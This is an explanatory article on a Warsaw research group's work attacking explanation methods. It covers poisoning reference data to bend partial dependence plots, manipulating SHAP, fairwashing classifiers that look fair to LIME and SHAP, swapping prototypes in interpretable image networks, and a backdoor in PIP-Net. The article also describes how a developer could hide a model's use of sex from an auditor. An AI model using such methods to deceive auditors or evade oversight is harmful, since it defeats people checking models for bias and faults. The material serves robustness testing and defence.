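# MI².AI's research on adversarial attacks against explanation methods

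## What does an explanation of a model show, and what does it depend on?

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model and some data and reports how the input features (a patient's age, an applicant's income, the pixels of a scan) affect the predictions. Analysts need these methods because many accurate models, including neural networks, are too complicated to interpret directly. Auditors use explanations to check a model for bias, developers use them to find bugs, and scientists use them to look for patterns the model has learned. All of them assume that the explanation reflects the model. Since 2019, researchers have found ways to deliberately change a model's explanation while the model keeps predicting as before.

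MI².AI, a research group in Warsaw, both builds explanation software and attacks explanation methods. Przemysław Biecek formed it in 2016, according to the group's page *The Team*, and its members work at Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw. Its main software is DALEX, which Biecek published for the R language in 2018 and the group brought to Python in 2021. DALEX works with any predictive model and can compute partial dependence plots, which the group later attacked. Hubert Baniecki, who studied at Warsaw University of Technology before starting a doctorate at the University of Warsaw, co-wrote the Python version and is the first author of the group's main papers on manipulation. Biecek now also directs the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology, where Baniecki is a researcher.

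The work on manipulation dates from 2021. That February, *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI* (Baniecki, 2021) summarised other people's attacks for data scientists. In May, *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) presented the group's own attack, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2022. A short 2022 paper presented an attack on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveyed the field, and its journal version came out in 2024. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) derived limits on how much a partial dependence plot can change. The latest manipulation paper, *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), was posted in March 2025 and published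 in a journal that December. It tests image classifiers designed to be interpretable.

More recently, the group used explanations to examine a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) found the model dangerously sensitive to clinically irrelevant artifacts. The attacks on explanation methods belong to the same programme, and the group's page *MI²RedTeam* lists them as red teaming, which means trying to break a system to find its weak points.

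### Post-hoc, local and global

Post-hoc explanations, which analysts compute after training without changing the model, can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as a patient's risk score. For a model with a smooth output, the simplest local explanation is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the prediction changes as each feature is changed slightly on its own. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over a dataset. Analysts often build global explanations from local ones by adding up the absolute values of each feature's contributions over many rows, then ranking the features by their totals.

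### Partial dependence, worked by hand

Partial dependence (PD) is a global explanation. It is the model's average prediction after the analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of a dataset. For a model f, a feature c and a value z, the definition is

PD_c(z) = E[ f(X with feature c set to z) ],

where the expectation E runs over the distribution of the other features. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice software averages over the N rows it has:

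estimated PD_c(z) = (1/N) Σ f(row i with feature c set to z).

Those N rows are the reference data, the dataset the analyst uses to compute an explanation. They don't have to be the data the model was trained on.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of heart disease from age and smoking. It predicts 0.1 for anyone aged 60 or under, 0.3 for non-smokers over 60, and 0.7 for smokers over 60. The reference data consist of four patients.

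| Patient | Age | Smoker | Prediction | Prediction with age set to 50 | Prediction with age set to 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 50 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 62 | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 70 | yes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | | | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The PD of age is therefore 0.1 at age 50 and 0.5 at age 65. Repeating the calculation at many ages and joining the points produces the plotted curve.

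The curve for age depends on the smoking column but not on the patients' real ages, which the calculation overwrites. If someone changes patient 2's record to non-smoker, the average at 65 falls from 0.5 to (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4, and the step in the curve shrinks by a quarter.

The calculation also runs the model on patients who do not exist. Patient 1 is 45, so the 65-year-old version of that patient is made up. This is harmless here, but when features are strongly related, the calculation can produce rows that no real case will ever resemble, as when an analyst sets age to 65 in a child's row and leaves height and weight unchanged. The model's output for such a row still counts towards the average.

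### SHAP

SHAP is a local method that divides one prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the reference data. The method adds the features one at a time, takes the values of those not yet added from the reference data, and measures how much each addition changes the average prediction. A feature's share is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders of the features.

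For patient 4, the prediction is 0.7 and the average is 0.3, which leaves 0.4 to divide between age and smoking. Adding age first raises the average from 0.3 to 0.5, while adding it after smoking raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. Age gets the mean of these two increases, 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.25, and smoking gets the remaining 0.15. If we change patient 2's record back to non-smoker, leaving patient 4's data and the model unchanged, the shares for patient 4 become 0.2 each, and age no longer looks more important than smoking.

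### A function of two things

In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek write an explanation as g(f, X), a function of a model f and a dataset X. Changing either the model or the data can therefore change the explanation, and most of the group's work follows from this. Baniecki and colleagues observed in 2021 that many explanation methods treat the dataset as fixed, and called this "a single point of failure". They proposed treating the whole dataset as the variable. With 1,000 rows and 10 features, a partial dependence curve is then a function of 10,000 numbers. Of these, 9,000 are outside the column plotted on the horizontal axis and can still affect the curve.

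Their 2024 paper gives the example of a model with two features that predicts 1 if x1·x2 > 0, that is, if the features have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. When x1 is positive, the model predicts 1 exactly when x2 is positive, so the PD of x1 equals the probability that x2 is positive. When x1 is negative, the PD equals the probability that x2 is negative. For this model, the PD plot for x1 therefore depends entirely on the distribution of x2.

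Let x2 be uniform between a and b, with a below zero and b above it. The PD of x1 is then b/(b − a) for positive x1 and −a/(b − a) for negative x1. (The paper's printed formula for negative x1 lacks the minus sign.) Three choices of range give three different plots of the same model:

| Range of x2 | PD for negative x1 | PD for positive x1 | Shape of the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | flat |
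| −1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | step up |
| −3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | step down |

Flipping the sign of x1 flips the prediction in every row, but a reader of the flat plot would probably conclude that x1 does not matter. The line is flat because the prediction rises in half the rows and falls in the other half, so the changes cancel out in the average.

Each of the three plots gives the correct average for its own population. A population in which x2 is mostly positive does get higher predictions when x1 is positive. It is a mistake to read the curve as a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the population.

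The example works because the two features interact, meaning that the effect of x1 depends on the value of x2. If a model only adds a term for x1 to a term for x2, changing the distribution of x2 shifts the PD curve of x1 up or down without changing its shape. Complex models tend to have many interactions, so changing the data can also change the shape of their PD curves.

Some versions of SHAP depend on the data even more heavily. The version worked above always gives a share of zero to a feature the model does not use. Conditional SHAP, a variant, fills in the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, so it can give an unused feature a nonzero share. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection* (2026) considers a classifier that uses feature B but not feature R, and proves that the sign of R's share can flip when the relation between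 R and B in the data reverses. If high B raises the score and high R goes with high B, then learning that R is high raises the expected score, and R gets a positive share. If high R goes with low B instead, the share is negative.

*RelShap* (2026), which proposes another variant of SHAP, reports that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference as long as the training data and the full data follow the same distribution. Problems arise when someone manipulates the reference data or skews them heavily. An analyst who draws a fair sample of the population of interest is probably safe from large accidental distortions, but an auditor who receives the sample from the company under audit can't be sure that it is fair.

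### Attacks before 2021

The earliest attack on an explanation method that Baniecki and Biecek found for their survey is by Ghorbani and colleagues, in 2019. It targeted gradient-based explanations of image classifiers, which map the pixels that influenced a prediction. The attackers altered a picture in small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, while keeping the total alteration tiny and the predicted class the same. The map for the altered picture was very different from the original map.

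Such an attack is possible because a prediction is like the height of a surface and a gradient is like its slope. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, so the surface is made of flat facets. A small step across the edge between two facets hardly changes the height but can change the slope abruptly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces both this attack and a stronger one, which Dombrowski and colleagues published later in 2019, to this geometry. Dombrowski's group chose a target map in advance and searched for an altered picture whose explanation came close to the target and whose prediction stayed close to the original. Ghorbani's group attributed the vulnerability more to the networks than to the explanation methods.

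Both attacks required access to the network's internals, but *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on image explanations that uses neither the architecture nor the weights. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that tiny changes to a language model's input can alter which concepts an interpretation tool finds inside the model, with little effect on what the model writes.

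Other early attacks changed the model rather than the data. Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained a network slightly so that it stayed accurate but its explanations became either uninformative or false in a way the attackers chose. Dimanov and colleagues used a similar technique to hide a model's unfairness. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) built a second model that closely imitated an unfair one but appeared to reason fairly, and offered it as the explanation. This is a form of fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair with a misleading explanation or substitute model.

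Slack and colleagues (2020) extended model manipulation to SHAP and to LIME, another local method, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The altered copies often look unlike any real row, for the same reason that PD creates unrealistic patients. Slack's group built a classifier with a detector that separated realistic rows from artificial ones. The classifier used a sensitive feature to decide on realistic rows and a harmless feature to decide on artificial ones. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which repeats the set-up, the sensitive feature was race in two datasets on crime and reoffending, and gender in a German dataset on loans. As *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts, LIME and SHAP consistently produced explanations that looked fair while the classifier discriminated against real people.

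Slack's method works only for someone who controls the model. Dimanov's group had already changed partial dependence (PD) plots, but only as a by-product of changing the network. Baniecki and colleagues say they were the first to target PD itself. Their 2021 attack altered only the reference data, so it needed no change to the model.

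## How can altered data change a partial dependence plot?

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki and colleagues imagine an audit involving a developer who has built a model that predicts heart attacks, an auditor who has to check it, and the patients who receive its predictions. Suppose the model should not use a patient's sex, although sex would help it predict. The auditor plans to look at the partial dependence plot for sex, so the developer supplies a poisoned dataset that makes the plot hide the effect. The model passes the audit, although its predictions still depend on sex.

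The attack assumes that the attacker can change the dataset at will and that the auditor never sees the original. The paper lists the second assumption as a limitation. That assumption is realistic when one company supplies both the model and the data, but much less so when the auditor collects the sample. The paper also mentions research review, where a scientist could alter the data so that a plot supports a false account of some phenomenon.

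### Two objectives

The attacker searches for a dataset that produces the desired curve. The search may alter any column except the one for the explained feature. To compare two curves x and y at I points along the horizontal axis, the authors use the mean squared distance:

distance(x, y) = (1/I) Σ (x_i − y_i)².

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a curve T in advance and looks for altered data X whose plot comes as close to it as possible:

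minimise distance(PD_c(X), T).

In what the authors call a robustness check, nobody chooses a curve. The search moves the plot as far as it can from the one computed on the original data X′:

maximise distance(PD_c(X), PD_c(X′)).

By default, the robustness check first centres both curves by subtracting each curve's average height. Without this step, the search can score well just by raising or lowering every prediction, which moves the curve up or down without changing its shape. Readers of a PD plot mostly look at the shape. The researchers compared the two versions on a neural network with three layers of 32 units, running each 30 times. The curves changed shape with centring but moved up or down without it, and most of the other models behaved the same way.

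In the earlier four-patient example, changing patient 2 to a non-smoker turned the PD of age from (0.1, 0.5) into (0.1, 0.4). After centring, the original curve is (−0.2, 0.2) and the new one is (−0.15, 0.15). They differ by 0.05 at both points, so the distance is 0.05² = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, is the typical gap between the curves in units of predicted probability.

### Two ways to search

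The gradient search calculates how a small change in each cell of the dataset would affect the objective, then adjusts the cells to improve it. This requires a model whose output has a usable slope with respect to its inputs, such as a neural network. A small change in a cell usually has no effect on a model made of decision trees, because its prediction stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps.

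The genetic search needs only the model's predictions. It starts from many slightly altered copies of the dataset, changes them at random, mixes columns from different copies, and tends to keep the copies with the best scores. It can handle any model, and it could in principle target other explanation methods because it doesn't use the formula for PD. The gradient search is faster and more accurate where it applies.

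### Why the attack needs interactions

Neither search can bend the curve of a model that simply adds up separate feature effects. Write such a model as f(x) = h(x_c) + r(other features). For any dataset,

PD_c(z) = h(z) + (average of r over the rows).

The altered columns affect only the second term, which centring removes. A linear model has this additive form, and its score on the paper's synthetic task was exactly 0. The function h can also be curved, so the protection extends to nonlinear additive models.

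On the heart disease data, the linear model scored slightly above 0, probably because a linear classifier converts its sum into a probability through an S-shaped curve. An extra year of age therefore adds less to a risk that is already close to 0 or 1, which creates a weak interaction between age and the other features.

The synthetic task, which the authors call friedman after the statistician who introduced PD, shows what stronger interactions allow. Its inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the quantity to predict is

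y = 10 sin(π·x1·x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5.

The attack targets the PD of x1, which interacts only with x2 in this formula. If a model had learned the formula perfectly, altering x3, x4 or x5 would only move the curve up or down, while altering x2 would change its shape. The table shows the first term's contribution to the PD for the original distribution of x2 and for three extreme alterations.

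| x2 in the reference data | At x1 = 0 | At x1 = 0.5 | At x1 = 1 | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | rises, then levels off |
| 0 in every row | 0 | 0 | 0 | flat |
| 0.5 in every row | 0 | 7.1 | 10 | rises throughout |
| 1 in every row | 0 | 10 | 0 | rises, then falls |

This works the same way as the earlier example of two features with matching signs. Trained models can also contain accidental interactions that the true formula lacks, which gives an attacker more columns to alter.

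### How far the curves moved

The second dataset, heart, is a public collection of patient records with 5 continuous and 8 categorical features. The attack targeted the PD of age and kept the categorical features fixed, so it could alter only the other four continuous features.

Baniecki and colleagues ran the gradient search 30 times on each of several neural networks, starting from different random alterations. The targeted attacks, which were meant to change whether the curve rises or falls, succeeded on both datasets and gave almost identical results across runs. The robustness checks tended to end at one of two opposite curves, so the researchers advise running the check several times.

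They then ran the genetic search six times on each of seven types of model. Three of these use decision trees, which predict through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many trees built independently, while boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts from the most similar known cases, and a support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with a boundary that can be curved.

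The paper multiplies the scores by 1,000 for friedman and by 1,000,000 for heart, so readers cannot compare the two columns directly. Dividing a heart score by 1,000,000 and taking the square root gives the typical shift in predicted probability.

| Model | Score on friedman | Score on heart | Typical shift on heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 152 | 20 | 0.004 |
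| Boosted trees | 127 | 77 | 0.009 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 164 | 133 | 0.012 |
| SVM | 576 | 451 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 269 | 501 | 0.022 |
| Decision tree | 332 | 798 | 0.028 |

The differences between models on heart are large, but the shifts are small. For the neural network, a shift of 0.022 is enough to reverse a straight line that rises by just under 0.04 over the whole age range. The same shift would barely change the look of a line that rose by 0.4. The ranking on friedman is also less certain, because the standard deviation of the SVM's score there, 580, is as large as the score.

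The paper's example for the feature sex, which uses an SVM on the same heart data, shows a much bigger change. The predicted probability is about 0.5 in one altered plot and about 0.7 in another, so at least one of them must be 0.1 or more away from the true plot. That is about five times the SVM's typical shift in the table. The two results are not directly comparable, because they concern different features and because the basic targeted objective also rewards vertical movement, which centring removes from the scores in the table.

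The scores are also only the largest changes the search found, so it is safer to read them as lower limits on what an attacker could do. In a separate gradient experiment on the heart dataset, the most vulnerable network scored 134, far below the 501 that the genetic search reached on a neural network, although the two networks may not have been the same.

### Does complexity make a plot easier to manipulate?

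The authors conclude that explanations become more vulnerable as models become more complex. Their clearest evidence comes from boosted trees on heart, where the score rose at every step:

| Number of trees | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, score on heart | 1 | 3 | 29 | 70 | 152 | 321 |
| Random forest, score on heart | 62 | 55 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

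In probability terms, the typical shift grew from 0.001 to 0.018 for boosted trees but fell from about 0.008 to 0.004 for random forests. On friedman, boosted trees went from 57 to 210, while random forests changed little, from 233 to 209.

Baniecki and colleagues attribute the contrast to the bias-variance trade-off. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern, while one with high variance depends too much on chance patterns in its training sample. Each new boosted tree lets the model fit finer detail, including chance interactions. A new tree in a random forest is only averaged with the others, so the quirks of individual trees tend to cancel out. The number of trees is therefore a poor measure of risk, and variance explains the results better than complexity does. This fits the paper's conclusion, which describes the explanations of low-variance models as robust.

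The neural networks show a similar pattern. On the heart dataset, a one-layer network scored 11 with 8 units and 6 with 128 units. A network with three layers of 128 units scored 134. Depth seems to have mattered more than width, perhaps because deeper networks combine features in more ways.

Another test added columns of random noise to the data before training. A network can learn spurious interactions with these columns even though they are unrelated to the outcome. With eight noise columns added to heart, the score of a network with three layers of 32 units rose from 41 to 227, which means the typical shift in the plot grew from about 0.006 to 0.015. Most other networks also became more vulnerable, though the score of a network with a single layer of 128 units on friedman fell from 54 to 39. Dropping useless features before training may therefore also make the plot more stable.

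### The age and sex examples

In the examples closest to a real audit, the authors attacked an SVM trained on the heart dataset. They altered only two columns, leaving the model and the patients' ages unchanged, and produced one plot in which the predicted probability of a heart attack rises with age and another in which it falls.

The attack on the plot for sex altered three columns of the data. One version hides the effect of sex by making the probability nearly equal for both sexes, at about 0.5, which can make an unfair model look fair. Someone who wants the model to look unfair can use the other version, which exaggerates the effect to about 0.7.

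To show how little the data had changed, Baniecki and colleagues report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1. Averaged over the columns, the distance was 0.027 for the rising age plot, 0.021 for the falling age plot, 0.026 for the concealed sex effect and 0.023 for the exaggerated sex effect. In a single bell-shaped column, shifting every value by less than a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to produce a distance of 0.027.

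The average may understate the alteration. If it includes the 11 columns that the age attack did not change, each counts as zero, and the two altered columns must average about 0.18. That would correspond to a shift of nearly half a standard deviation.

A column-by-column measure also cannot detect changes in how the columns relate to each other. Suppose age raises the risk only for smokers with high blood pressure, and that two of four patients smoke and two have high blood pressure. If the smokers are the two with normal blood pressure, the PD of age is flat. If they are the two with high blood pressure, their predictions rise with age, so the curve rises too. Both datasets contain two smokers and two patients with high blood pressure, so the distance for every column is 0. The limits that the group derived in 2024 use a distance between whole distributions, which detects such changes.

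### The companion attack on SHAP

*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, a two-page paper by Baniecki and Biecek (2022), extended the idea to SHAP. Its algorithm alters tabular data and works with any model. According to the survey by Baniecki and Biecek, it is again a genetic search. They tested it on tasks from healthcare and finance. The experiments used boosted trees on the heart data and on a dataset about apartments, and covered both local SHAP values and global feature rankings.

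Editing the explained feature's values in the reference data can change SHAP values, even for a purely additive model, but it doesn't affect PD, which overwrites those values. For example, if a model adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age, a 60-year-old's SHAP value for age is 0.1 when the mean age in the reference data is 50, but 0.02 when it is 58.

According to the survey, an attack on a global explanation may also alter local explanations, which could help an auditor notice the attack. The survey also cites Laberge (2022), who manipulated SHAP more effectively in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* while trying to keep the change in the data small.

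### Limits, and a use for the attack

The PD experiments used small datasets. Baniecki and colleagues tried larger ones but left them out because critics might say that size exaggerated the results. They add that analysts often compute PD and SHAP from 100 to 1,000 rows.

The restriction to continuous columns matters more for fairness audits. The experiments omitted Adult and COMPAS, which researchers often use to study discrimination, because most of the features in these datasets are categorical. The sex example shows that the attack can target a categorical feature, but it still depended on continuous columns elsewhere in the data. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work on data with few continuous columns.

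"Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning" (2022) does not test whether an auditor could detect the poisoning. The attack's objectives do not penalize changes to the data, so it is probably easier to detect than an attack designed for stealth. The paper suggests adding such a penalty, and another for changing the model's average prediction, so that an attack would leave less evidence.

"Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning" expresses the hope that nobody is poisoning data in this way, and presents the method as a robustness check that analysts can run on their own plots. If a modest change to the data turns a rising curve into a falling one, the original curve is weak evidence about the model. The age attack worked through changes to resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, which suggests that the SVM's use of age depends on those two features.

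The paper also advises against using PD to explain very complex models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one synthetic dataset and one small medical one, especially when typical shifts on the medical data were below 0.03. The results better support a narrower rule that an analyst should not rely on a gentle slope in the PD plot of a high-variance model without first checking how easily the slope reverses.

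## Do some explanation methods or model types resist manipulation?

The 2022 attack distorted PD curves, so an analyst might hope to avoid it by choosing another explanation method or another kind of model. The group later examined both options. To study explanation methods, Baniecki and colleagues worked with Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl of LMU Munich on a 2024 paper that compares PD with two other ways of plotting a feature's effect.

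### Three ways to draw the curve

PD sets a feature to the chosen value in every row, however unrealistic the result. Conditional dependence (CD) uses only the rows whose real value is already close to the chosen one:

CD_c(z) = E[ f(X with feature c set to z), given that X_c = z ].

For CD at age 65, the software averages the predictions only for patients of about 65, not the children. This avoids most artificial rows but mixes the effects of correlated features. Suppose a model predicts risk from smoking alone, and the older patients in the data smoke more. The CD curve for age will rise even though the model does not use age. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) gives this as a reason such plots are of limited use.

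Accumulated local effects (ALE) also rely on nearby rows, but they average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions. The software cuts the age axis into intervals. For the patients in each interval, it moves age from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in the prediction. The height of the curve at age 65 is the sum of these averages over all intervals up to 65. For the smoking model, every change is 0, so the ALE curve for age is correctly flat. For the four heart patients in the earlier example, the average change is 0 between 40 and 60 and 0.4 between 60 and 70, the same step that PD shows.

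### How far can altered data move a curve?

Let u stand for the features other than the explained one, with distribution p before the alteration and p′ after it. PD at z is the average of f(z, u), so the alteration changes it by

PD(z) − PD′(z) = ∫ f(z, u) [p(u) − p′(u)] du.

Suppose the size of a prediction never exceeds B. Replacing f with B and the bracket with its absolute value can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

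|PD(z) − PD′(z)| ≤ B ∫ |p(u) − p′(u)| du = 2B × total variation distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The factor 2 appears because the integral includes both the probability gained in some regions and the equal amount lost in others.

The earlier model with two features, which predicts 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign, shows how loose this bound can be. If the range of x2 changes from between −1 and 1 to between −1 and 3, the probability that x2 exceeds 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. No other event's probability changes by more, so the distance is 0.5. With B = 1, the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which rules nothing out because the PD always lies between 0 and 1. The PD for positive x1 actually moves from 0.5 to 0.75, a change of 0.25.

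Subtracting 0.5 from every predicted probability removes part of the slack, because it cuts B to 0.5 without changing the difference between the two curves. The bound then equals the total variation distance, and it can't be tightened further without knowing more about the model. For example, a model that predicts 1 only when x2 is above 1 would have a PD of 0 under the old range and 0.5 under the new one, a difference equal to the total variation distance.

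The bound is useful when someone has edited only a few rows. If an attacker rewrites 5 rows out of 1,000, the distance between the original and altered data is at most 0.005, and no point on a classifier's PD curve can move by more than 0.01, however complex the model. But the 2022 attacks nudged values throughout whole columns. If no altered row matches an original one, the distance is 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any change to the curve. An analyst can instead estimate the smooth distributions behind the rows, but Baniecki and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to error. An auditor who has only the altered data can't calculate the distance at all. The bound also limits only how far points on the curve can move up or down, so it is no tighter for an additive model, whose curve keeps its shape when the data changes.

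The paper derives similar limits for the other methods, and for changes to the model:

| Method | Most that altered data can move the curve | Most that a changed model can move the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PD | 2 × largest prediction × distance between the old and new distributions of the other features | largest gap between the two models' predictions on any input, realistic or not |
| CD | the same, but comparing only cases with the chosen value | largest gap between their predictions on inputs in the data's domain |
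| ALE | 2 × steepest slope of the model × length of axis covered so far × largest distance between the distributions at any one value | length of axis covered so far × largest gap between the two models' slopes |

The ALE limits widen from left to right because ALE adds up changes along the axis. The limit for altered data applies only to models with a maximum slope, which rules out decision trees, whose predictions jump.

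Attackers can exploit PD's use of unrealistic inputs. Xin and colleagues built a model that kept the original predictions on realistic inputs but gave different ones on the artificial rows that PD creates, much as Slack's group had done against SHAP. On car insurance and criminal justice data, the resulting plots looked neutral while the model kept almost all of its discriminatory predictions. An auditor could not detect the manipulation by inspecting the data.

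How far an attacker can move the curve with this trick depends on the share of rows that are artificial. If 30% of the rows at some value are artificial, the attacker can move a classifier's curve at that value by up to 0.3. CD uses few artificial rows, so it should be much harder to fool this way.

### What happened in the experiments

To test altered data, Baniecki and colleagues took ready-made neural networks for three datasets: HELOC (9,871 credit records), Pima (768 records of patients tested for diabetes) and Synthetic (5,000 artificial rows). For each network, they chose the features of least, middling and greatest importance and tried to move the curve at three points. They altered only two other influential columns, using either random noise or the genetic search from the 2022 attack.

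The search could change the explanation drastically in most cases on Pima, but on Synthetic it often moved the curve only slightly. On average PD was more robust than CD, perhaps because CD averages over fewer rows, which leaves the search fewer cells to get right. CD does look safer than PD when the model is manipulated instead of the data. The search also attacked each point separately, so a big shift at one point does not mean that a single altered dataset could bend the whole curve.

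To test how the explanations respond to changes in the model, the researchers added three datasets, on income, loans and heart disease, for a total of six. They used a randomisation test that other researchers introduced in 2018 for explanations of image classifiers. The tester adds random noise to a network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checks how the explanation changes. The PD and CD curves changed as the noise spread. In many cases the ALE curves changed far less, even when the noise had reduced the network's accuracy.

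This apparent robustness is a fault here. An explanation should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, but noise in the weights destroys what the network has learned. If the curve for the ruined network resembles the curve for the working one, a reader can't learn much from it about either. A method that drew the same flat line for every model would be perfectly robust but useless. In an audit, the ALE plot might hardly change if a developer replaced an approved model with a different one.

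ALE also has a weakness that involves no attacker. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), including Casalicchio and Bischl, studied how far ALE and PD curves stray from the true effect when no one manipulates them. ALE was particularly sensitive to the number of rows, probably because each interval contains only some of them. For PD, they proved that the sampling error in the centred curve disappears when the explained feature has no interactions. Interactions therefore make a PD curve less reliable even without an attack, as well as easier to manipulate.

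### Networks that point to examples

Some researchers would rather avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model, so important decisions should be made with models that people can follow directly. Many researchers also believe such models are safer. Baniecki and Biecek tested that belief for deep networks in *Birds look like cars*.

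Their main target was the prototype-based network, an image classifier that explains its output by showing similar patches from stored example images. The network turns each patch of a new image into a list of numbers and scores how similar it is to stored lists, called prototypes. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. In the best-known designs, every prototype comes from a patch of a real training image, so the software can show the user the two patches side by side, such as two similar wings.

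However, the user compares pictures while the network compares numbers, and the two kinds of similarity may not match. To demonstrate this, Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, a 2024 network that Rudin co-authored, to recognise 200 species of birds. They then replaced its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars whose numbers were close to the originals. They also tried patches from bird species that the network had never seen. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three versions of ProtoViT.

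| Version | Original bird prototypes | Unseen bird species | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny (the smallest) | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

The most accurate version lost only 1.5 percentage points when it had to recognise birds by their likeness to cars, and it did no better with unseen birds than with cars. The smallest version lost 6.7 points. Choosing the patches carefully made a large difference. When the researchers simply trained the networks with car images in the step that fixes the prototypes, accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%. They suggest this may be why nobody had noticed the problem before.

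The explanations from the altered networks look absurd. One network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Blue birds matched blue car parts. The network did make these comparisons, so the explanations accurately describe its calculation, but they don't help anyone understand why the bird is an auklet. When the patches come from birds, a user sees a plausible likeness and assumes that the network relies on it, which Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias.

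The swap to cars is a weak way to deceive users, because a headlight beside a bird's eye would alert almost anyone. The unseen species are a more realistic threat, because their patches still look like birds and the two larger versions lost less than 2 points after the swap. The experiment shows that a convincing likeness between two patches is poor evidence of what the network has learned. The paper's broader conclusion, that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", rests on only one design and one bird dataset.

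The swap does not work on PIP-Net, another prototype-based network, because its prototypes are not copies of real patches. The software displays a prototype by finding the closest patches in a collection of images, so what the user sees depends on that collection, much as a PD curve depends on the reference data. In tests on skin lesions and bone X-rays, Baniecki and Biecek also gave PIP-Net a backdoor, so that a small mark in the image could change the diagnosis while the explanation concealed the reason. The mark changed the prediction about 85% of the time.

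### Does the attacker have too much access?

In both experiments the attacker has full access to the model and the data. A developer with that much control could simply build a bad model, but the results are still relevant to real threats. In an audit, the developer is the party under suspicion, and a hospital might download a network from a source it can't check. The car experiment is also evidence against the claim that prototypes make a network understandable, whether or not anyone attacks one.

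The objection is stronger when the owner is honest and keeps the model secure. Prototype-based networks might then have an advantage, since an outsider would have to falsify the explanation as well as the prediction. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) found that, in terms of accuracy, prototype-based networks were as vulnerable as ordinary ones to attackers who could not see the model's parameters. The researchers attacked only the predictions, so strange explanations might still have revealed some of the attacks.

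### Concept bottleneck models

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications. Such a network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In the original design, people label the concepts in the training images, so there are no stored patches for an attacker to swap. A user can check whether each predicted concept appears in the picture. A short list of concepts should also leave the network fewer misleading shortcuts, and any that remain will involve named concepts.

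The paper argues for these advantages but does not test them. It also states that there was no existing work on backdoors in concept bottleneck models. However, *CAT* (2024) had already reported a backdoor that acts through the concepts, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) had proposed a defence.

Two studies from 2026 give further reasons for doubt. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far the concept scores must move to change the predicted class, using 15 species of birds. In a standard model the distance was 0.46. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so this is like moving a single concept by less than half its range. Sridhar reports that a new training method raised the distance to over 4,200 and reduced accuracy by about 2%. That distance can't be literal, because no two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are more than about 18 apart. If no possible change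 in the scores could alter the prediction, the model would assign every picture to the same class. The study is therefore better evidence that the standard model is vulnerable than that the new training method protects it.

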